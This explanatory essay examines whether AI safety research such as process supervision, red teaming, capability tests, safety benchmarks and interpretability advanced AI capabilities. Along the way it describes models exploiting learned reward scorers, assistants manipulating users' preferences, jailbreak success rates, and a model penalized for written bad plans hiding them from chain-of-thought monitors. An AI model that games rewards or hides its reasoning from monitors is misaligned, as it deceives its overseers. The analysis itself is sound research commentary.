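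*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) raised a safety concern beyond mistakes in math. An assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when the assistant takes it, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for that action. The assistant could still influence their preferences, but training would no longer encourage it to.

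The drawback is that someone has to understand the steps. A program can score a computer chip's layout by its size and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Process supervision also favours strategies that people already understand. Safety researchers liked this limit, but it could keep a model from finding better ones.

### Grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on final answers alone and another to imitate complete human solutions, which they counted as process supervision.

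Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model. They trained an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and a process reward model on people's judgments of where 1,560 solutions first went wrong. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly answered problems in which people found a mistake in the reasoning.

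| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers but different reasoning, even though a final answer is a few tokens long and a human solution runs to hundreds. One model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% means little.

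Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions matched people's judgments of individual steps more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that bad steps were easier for the model to recognize than wrong answers. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour such as manipulating a user can improve the outcome. So although process supervision is convenient to measure in mathematics, experiments there are a poor test of the danger that motivated it, which is that training on outcomes can reward such behaviour.

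### Let's Verify Step by Step

OpenAI tried the idea on a larger scale in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used models built from GPT-4 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Contractors read the model's solutions and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer, because these exposed the reward model's errors. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

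The finished reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these probabilities. Suppose the problem asks what percentage 16 correct answers out of 64 represents. With invented probabilities, two solutions might score as follows:

| Step | Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write 16/64 | 0.99 | Write 16/64 | 0.99 |
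| 2 | Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4 | 0.95 | Cross out both sixes to get 1/4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Convert 1/4 to 25% | 0.98 | Convert 1/4 to 25% | 0.98 |
| Score | | 0.92 | | 0.10 |

The process reward model scores solution A higher. An outcome reward model would have learned from data that labelled both solutions correct. Multiplying the step probabilities also lowers the scores of long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this, but it worked slightly less well in OpenAI's tests.

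The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the process reward model scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

The main comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. So Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled version with smaller models, in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and every small reward model learned from the same solutions. Process supervision still did clearly better. They thought the DeepMind study had found no such advantage because it used too few step labels.

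### A negative alignment tax

OpenAI announced these results in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023). The announcement said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and that this could encourage companies to adopt it.

Process supervision improved performance, but its safety benefit was assumed. A LessWrong post sharing the announcement under the same title, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, pointed out that the experiments were about improving or eliciting capabilities and were connected to safety only by analogy. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later, so they didn't test whether a model trained on step rewards would reason more honestly or learn to write steps that merely looked good.

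The claim of a negative tax also leaves out the cost of labeling. Contractors produced more than a million step labels, including those the researchers later discarded, whereas a program can check a final answer almost for free. Checking each step improved accuracy but cost more, and the cost turned out to matter more for the next generation of models.

Nearly all of the gain was elicitation. The reward model did not improve the model that wrote the solutions, and could only pick out good solutions from those already written. For one trigonometry problem, the model's success rate was 0.1%, so about two of its 1,860 attempts would have been correct. The reward model picked a correct one, but a customer would have to pay for all 1,860 attempts to get it.

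### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards checked by a program

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best test of whether these models needed process supervision, because the company published its method and its failed attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned from rewards a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran tests. A smaller rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm compared each solution's reward r with the rest of the group:

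A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because A applies to the whole solution, training reinforces every step that led to a right answer, including the crossing out of sixes, and discourages the good steps that came before an error in a wrong one.

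Despite this crude signal, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek had skipped the usual training on human solutions because it thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model discovered, but safety researchers had valued that limit.

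DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model trained against a learned scorer ends up exploiting it, so the company has to keep retraining the scorer. The size of R1-Zero's training run illustrates the labelling problem. Its 10,400 training steps used about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as OpenAI's contractors had labelled.

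DeepSeek's finding is consistent with OpenAI's result. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. But it found that these reward models added too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It also cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

The finished R1 solved 97.3% of the same 500 MATH problems, which had become a standard benchmark, with one attempt at each. OpenAI had reached 78.2% by using a reward model to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem. The two results are only loosely comparable because the underlying models differ.

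Rewards for final answers can evidently improve a model's reasoning without examples from o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released before R1. The web pages in R1's pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned its reasoning from them. DeepSeek therefore repeated the training on a small model from August 2024, a month before o1 came out. The small model scored 22.3% on AIME after this training, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. But o1 may still have persuaded other companies that such training was worth the effort.

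### What is known about o1

OpenAI has published much less about its own method. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and improved with more training and more time to think. It doesn't say whether the rewards applied to steps, final answers or both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought o1 had learned from human examples of step-by-step reasoning, and linked this to the 2023 paper. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, instead describes reinforcement learning that makes the model better at searching for a solution within its chain of thought, without a separate search program.

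The overlap in people is clearer than the overlap in methods. OpenAI's credits for o1 list 21 foundational contributors to the reasoning research. They include Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and Francis Song, who worked on the DeepMind study.

Lightman has described the new method as a break with earlier methods. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematics, and that his colleagues had built "bespoke systems" for it. He said a model trained with the o1 method then scored higher than all of them. It also backtracked when it got stuck, which surprised him in a model that predicts one token after another.

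Learned scorers remained in use in one role, ranking many attempts at the same problem. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Lightman and colleagues had used their reward model the same way, though OpenAI hasn't said whether o1's scorer scored individual steps.

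### Step and proof checkers return

Proofs have no separate final answer to check, so the reasoning itself has to be checked. In November 2025, ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that looks for faults in proofs, and its verdicts are used to reward a model that writes them. The verifier sometimes reported faults that didn't exist, as OpenAI's code critic had, so DeepSeek added a check on its criticisms. DeepSeek also rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing its own mistakes. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification so that it could label them without human annotators.

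Step rewards also returned, mostly without human labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces a line of work from Lightman and colleagues to two 2024 systems, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that label steps automatically. The basic method is to stop a solution after a step, have a model finish it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If seven of eight attempts succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes another method, PRIME, which learns to score steps using only final-answer labels.

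These methods are cheap, but they drop the part of process supervision that safety researchers cared about, which is whether a person would endorse each step. The automatic label measures whether a step helps to get the answer. Suppose a model converts 16/64 to a percentage by first crossing out the sixes. That leaves 1/4, and nearly every attempt to finish from there will reach 25%, so the step gets a good label even though no teacher would accept it.

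Researchers still disagree about how far to trust learned step scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models, which produce these scores, usually fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than models prompted to criticize each step. *VeriGate* (2026) says step scores speed up learning but warns against using them as the main reward, because models learn to exploit the scores' flaws. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Tencent, uses them more narrowly, to find the first wrong step, so that training can penalize the error without penalizing the good work before it.

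Another answer is to have a program check the steps as well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the weaknesses that programmed checks of final answers had removed, since a model can game it and nobody can see how it produces its scores. The paper proposes breaking a task into operations with declared input and output types, which a program can check exactly. It also cites recent work that trains step scorers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Programmed checks are much harder to fool, but they only cover requirements that someone can write down precisely.

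### Whether safety work produced the advance

On the public evidence, process supervision didn't cause the advance in reasoning. DeepSeek tried it, dropped it and still matched o1, scoring 79.8% on the 2024 AIME against o1's 79.2% in DeepSeek's own comparison. Even if OpenAI used step rewards without disclosing it, they weren't necessary. Rewarding final answers didn't come from this safety research either. Uesato and colleagues took their version from an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, and included it as the alternative to process supervision.

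There is a stronger argument that the work prepared the way for the advance. It gave the field a large public dataset and a standard test, and gave several of o1's builders years of practice in judging mathematical reasoning. It also contributed directly to the later verifiers, although others would probably have developed them within a year or so, because mathematical proofs so obviously need checking.

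How much of this work counts as a spillover from safety research depends on whose purpose one considers. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, was among the researchers on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which gives alignment reasons for process supervision. But Lightman belonged to a team called MathGen, and Gizbot's *ChatGPT was a happy accident* quotes him as saying, "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning". A company that wanted models to be better at mathematics would have paid for much of this work anyway. The work is closer to capability research with a good safety argument than to safety research that accidentally improved capabilities, so a budget that assigned all of it to safety would be misleading.

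### What became of readable reasoning

Process supervision was meant to produce reasoning that people could read and approve. Reasoning models mostly do have readable chains of thought, but largely because they start from models trained on human text. Even that starting point doesn't guarantee readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since nothing in its reward favoured clarity. For R1, DeepSeek added some conversational examples and a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, so readability had a small positive alignment tax, which DeepSeek accepted because users preferred the result.

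With o1, OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the one in its 2023 paper. It wants to monitor o1's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as plans to manipulate a user. OpenAI argued that this works only if the chain of thought shows the model's reasoning unaltered, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or to please users. A model penalized for writing down a bad plan may stop writing it down and carry it out anyway. Rewarding only steps that people approve of could therefore remove the evidence that monitoring relies on. The risk is smaller when the reward depends on whether a line of algebra is correct than when it depends on whether the model's intentions look acceptable.

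DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based its harmlessness reward on the reasoning as well. Including the reasoning may keep dangerous instructions out of text that users can see, but it also rewards the model for making its reasoning look harmless.

Reasoning has helped safety without step labels. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and on one test of resistance to jailbreaks, the score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for o1-preview. Reasoning ability alone doesn't have this effect. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s own jailbreak tests, R1 without its external filter gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time. The rate was 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same pre-trained model, and 12.1% for o1, which refused most of the requests.

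Even an untouched chain of thought is imperfect evidence of how a model reasons. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that the written steps need not match the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. They added that this matters most where a model might have an incentive to deceive.

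## Red teaming, capability tests and safety benchmarks

A company that can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still test its behavior. In red teaming, testers try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can fix the faults. Capability tests measure how well a model performs a task, and safety teams use them to find out when it could do serious damage. Safety benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that score properties such as honesty or fairness. This work is meant to help people learn about models rather than improve them, but developers train on the faults that testers find and compete for better scores.

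### Attacks by paid workers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to get harmful replies out of Anthropic's chat models. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful. They attacked models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain model
- a model whose prompt contained 14 examples of good behaviour
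- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, but size made little difference for the other versions. Models that picked from 16 replies were the best protected, though apparently because they dodged questions.

The finding about RLHF and size is less secure than it looks, because it relies on harmlessness scores from the same model that the RLHF models were trained to score well on. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, but they were also noisy. When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement about how well the attacks had worked was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

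The red-team attacks were also used to train the reward model behind Anthropic's first RLHF assistant. Anthropic directed 17,739 of them at a single model because it needed the workers' comparisons of that model's replies. The same wages therefore paid for both finding faults and training a product, and any division of them between the two would be arbitrary.

Red teaming by crowdworkers also left gaps. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that the crowdworkers could judge whether instructions for making a bomb would work. None of them tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the models had learned some Python.

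### Attacks written by models

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, replaced the workers with a language model that wrote test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier flagged 18,444 offensive replies to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7%. Training the question-writer by reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word, so a team that only counted successful attacks would have kept finding one fault.

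The automated questions compared well in difficulty and variety with 2,598 questions written by people. People wrote openly offensive questions more often, which suggests that the two approaches expose different faults.

By 2026 automated attackers could beat people at some red-teaming work. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, separate models that try to block content such as help with biological weapons. It also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past the classifiers. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that did this at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that it succeeded in October. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had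 taken weeks to months.

Anthropic published more about the system, called Anvil, in November. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), human testers in one biosecurity bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe flaw for only one of the eight questions. In a separate information-security test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

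Anvil runs on Claude, so capability research helps safety here. A more capable Claude should improve Anvil's red teaming with little extra safety spending, though it should also help anyone who gets hold of a similar system to carry out attacks.

### Whether fixing the faults made money

Perez and colleagues started from a commercial problem. Companies often can't deploy a language model because it might harm users in unpredictable ways. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Perez and colleagues' results pointed to specific fixes, including removing certain examples from the training text and blocking certain phrases.

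Red teaming for faults like Tay's clearly makes a product easier to sell. Any company with a public chatbot would pay for this work anyway, so a safety funder who pays for it probably changes little.

Most customers would never notice a missing safeguard against biological weapons. Such a safeguard earns money mainly because a company has promised not to sell certain models without it. Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for that protection included regularly updating its classifiers with the results of red teaming and bug bounties. Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap lists both among the protections on the company's most powerful models.

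Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June 2026 with added safeguards, is a good test of this work's commercial value. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Mythos off the public market, the safeguards made the product possible, and Fable's revenue is partly a return on safety research. A less cautious company would have released the model in April without paying to build and run safeguards, and compared with that company, Anthropic also lost two months of sales. The safeguards did not make the model itself more capable in either case.

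Some red-team results are also good advertising. Fortune (2026) led with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 excelled at finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and reported that it had found more than 500 during tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. This result is a reasonable warning to governments and an equally good reason for a software company to buy the model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the team exists to produce evidence of emerging risks and to prototype defences, and its work now includes a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects.

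### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test for a dangerous capability has to measure the best a model can do. If the testers write a clumsy prompt, the model may fail at something a determined user could get it to do. Safety teams therefore need to be good at elicitation, a skill product teams also want.

Testers can easily fail to elicit a model's full abilities, as Anthropic's experience shows. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the model, and it began tracking such gaps. Another set of evaluations finished three days late because the team was still improving its elicitation techniques.

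These techniques were already public, so Anthropic's testers added nothing new to capability research by using them. The spillover would be larger if a safety team found a better way to run a model on long tasks. The safety team could hardly keep that method from the product team, since a safety test is supposed to show what the model can do when skilled people use it.

Results near a threshold are also hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. A good measure of a model's ability to automate AI research would be useful for safety, but it would also give capability researchers a target to optimize for.

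### SWE-bench Verified

The best example is a programming test. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models, included autonomy as one of those risks. A key part of the framework's "Medium" level for autonomy was a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own, so OpenAI needed a way to measure that ability.

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and other academic researchers had already built a coding benchmark called SWE-bench. Each task starts from a real problem reported in an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model gets the problem report and the project's code from before the repair. It edits the code, and a program then runs tests to check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works.

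Some of these tasks were unfair. A good fix could fail because the report left out something the tests required. OpenAI had people check the tasks, and in August 2024 it released the ones that passed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The set has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

Removing impossible tasks from a benchmark helps others as much as it helps a safety team. In an invented example, 30 of 100 tasks are impossible, so a model that can solve 80% of the fair ones scores 56. A safety team that had decided to act at 70 would do nothing, even though the model had passed that threshold on the fair tasks. A product team that improved the model from 80% to 90% on the fair tasks would see the score rise by only 7 points, from 56 to 63. With the impossible tasks removed, the safety team would get its warning and the product team would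 see the full 10-point gain.

Companies soon used the test to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the test became a standard metric in launches of frontier models. By 2026, OpenAI considered it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

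OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If both figures are right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, so some broken tasks can still be passed. Some tests probably accept bad fixes, or models had learned what the tests expected.

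Safety organizations now follow the same scores as AI companies. The Center for AI Safety explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it tracks this newer test to monitor capabilities and inform safety discussions. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026) says that tests requiring more than bug fixes, such as adding features to a program, are replacing the whole SWE-bench family.

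OpenAI's safety purpose was sincere, and it still tracks this ability under its framework. The capability spillover was probably small, because academics had built the original benchmark, companies were already selling programming assistants, and somebody would have fixed the tasks once models did well enough for the errors to matter. OpenAI may have given the field a reliable programming test several months early.

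GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer even with a search engine so that researchers could use them in experiments on scalable oversight. Developers now use it mainly to show that their models are good at science. Researchers at Scale AI used it this way in their work on rubrics.

### How a test can guide training

Most directly, the answers can get into the training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the original fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect text for pre-training. A model may then reproduce a memorized fix instead of working it out, even if nobody meant to cheat.

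Developers can also copy the benchmark's format. Any open-source project with a repaired bug and a set of tests can supply a new practice task whose reward a program can calculate. A developer can make thousands of these tasks without using any of the 500 in the benchmark. Training on them makes the model better at repairing software, although its benchmark score may exaggerate how well it would do other programming work.

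Even a developer who keeps every similar task out of training will use the test to make decisions. Suppose a team trains models on two mixtures of data, and the models score 52% and 55%. The team keeps the second mixture and tries another change. After 20 such choices, the test has shaped the model even though none of its tasks were in the training data.

A score also depends on the software around the model, including the tools it can use and the instructions it gets. A company preparing a launch has a strong incentive to tune this software for a higher score. The organizers of the SWE-bench leaderboard avoid such tuning so that they can compare models fairly.

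These problems make a test less useful as a warning. Contamination at least errs on the side of caution, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. But a safety team can't act on a warning that every new model triggers. Keeping its tests private would prevent most of these problems, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of the results.

An Open Philanthropy staff member expected better measurements of AI agents to shorten AI timelines. That effect is real, but its size is hard to estimate. Companies that sell programming assistants would have built their own programming tests, and a public test mostly gets them all working on the same one.

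### The "Safetywashing" study

Scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability, a problem Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out in 2022. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how common this was across the field. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety, and they set out to find which safety benchmarks make this easy.

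Their method has four steps.

1. **Make a table.** Each row is a model and each column is a capability benchmark. The study had 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. The researchers rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
2. **Find the first principal component.** This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark. Among all weights whose squares add up to 1, these make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Benchmarks that rise and fall together get large weights.
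3. **Calculate a capability score.** Model i's score is w₁B(i,1) + w₂B(i,2) + … + w₁₂B(i,12), where B(i,j) is its rescaled result on benchmark j and w is the weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
4. **Compare the rankings.** The researchers ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

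Here is a small version with four invented models and only two capability tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Withholding dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.47 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.09 | 35 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.57 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 1.98 | 50 | 70 | 40 |

When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, both get a weight of about 0.71. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in mathematics and 0.73 below in knowledge, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.73), or −1.47.

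If no models tie, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D change places. The sum of d² is therefore 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. For jailbreak resistance the sum is 10 and the correlation is 0. The last column reverses the capability ranking exactly, which gives −100%.

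### Which benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as a low correlation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
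|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving responses people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
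| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave more ethically in the games. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they showed more dangerous knowledge on WMDP. The WMDP result is unsurprising, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology, but it is a good reason not to assume that more capable models are safer overall.

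How closely a safety benchmark tracks capability can depend as much on the metric as on the property being measured. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration on the same language questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. In a simplified form that considers only the model's chosen answer, it is the squared calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so using the Brier score to measure calibration makes the second model seem much better calibrated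 when it is only more accurate.

A benchmark may be misused even when its creators warn against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, which a biased model will answer with a stereotype, and unambiguous ones, which contain enough information to answer correctly. The creators included the unambiguous questions as a comparison. Scores on these had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous questions. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric.

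### Objections to the method

A correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability across existing models doesn't establish what the benchmark measures. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have usually done more safety work on them, so a benchmark that measured only the effect of that work could still correlate closely with capability.

Among the four invented models, jailbreak resistance had no correlation with capability. Now suppose that developers start training against jailbreaks, but only with their latest models, C and D, whose scores rise to 85 and 90. The two rankings become identical, and the correlation rises from 0 to 100%. Safety work caused the whole change, and the benchmark stayed the same. Someone who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing which models to include.

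The researchers accept much of this. They don't claim that the correlations are causal or permanent, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as training methods change. They treat a correlation as a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

The results for models with only pre-training partly answer the objection that safety post-training explains the correlations, since these models had not gone through it. Their capability still had a correlation of 69.7% with TruthfulQA, 64.2% with MT-Bench and −65.6% with sycophancy. General ability therefore probably accounts for much of the pattern on these benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for the models people use now, because every model in the study came out before OpenAI's o1.

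Another objection is that a benchmark can be useful for safety research even if its raw scores follow capability. An oversight experiment with GPQA uses the same model throughout and measures how much a particular kind of help improves a non-expert's accuracy. A more capable model might raise every score without making one kind of help better than another. Ren and colleagues similarly accept that the Brier score can fairly compare calibration techniques on a single model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to this restriction once a benchmark becomes popular. Early researchers on image recognition under blur and noise used metrics that adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

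The practical dispute is over what to fund. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety score rises reliably with scale, companies will raise it as they make better models, and safety researchers should work on something else. This is convincing for benchmarks that test whether models answer factual questions correctly, but less so for benchmarks that cover only the easy part of a problem. Models that get better at pleasing people in ordinary conversations will score higher on MT-Bench, but a higher score is weak evidence of how they behave when a user asks for something dangerous or when nobody can check their work. Ren and colleagues agree that current alignment benchmarks don't capture such cases well, which is a reason to build better tests before concluding that scale has solved the problem.

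They also describe how capability work comes to count as safety work. Researchers may use the label to seek grants, as Guest and colleagues warned. Other work gets the label because a well-known safety researcher did it, or because a company wants to look responsible, especially under public pressure. A company's safety spending could grow for any of these reasons without its models becoming safer. Its benchmark scores might not show this, because about half of them would improve with a larger model anyway.

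## Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, which benchmarks don't measure. A model might behave well only while being tested, and researchers who could understand its computations might catch deception that tests missed. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch closest to AI safety, researchers try to break a trained network into parts whose functions people can understand.

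Many safety researchers thought interpretability was the safety work least likely to speed up capabilities, because it aimed to explain existing models rather than build better ones. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that most capability advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, added that such attempts usually make performance worse.

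Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers that built on interpretability findings. Both proposed new designs for language models and drew on Anthropic's research into how models continue repeated text.

### How an induction head works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head brings in information from relevant earlier tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a kind of head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. They hoped that understanding such structures would help researchers fix safety problems in current models and anticipate problems in later ones.

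Take the text "Mira Voss left. Mira", with each word as one token. The name is invented, so the model can't have memorized it. Two heads in different layers work together to predict the next word:

1. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Voss" now also holds the information that "Mira" came just before.
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head searches for a position that "Mira" came before. It finds "Voss" and makes "Voss" more likely as the next token.

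The same circuit works on random tokens because it follows a rule rather than a stored list of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that handled looser matches, such as a word and its translation.

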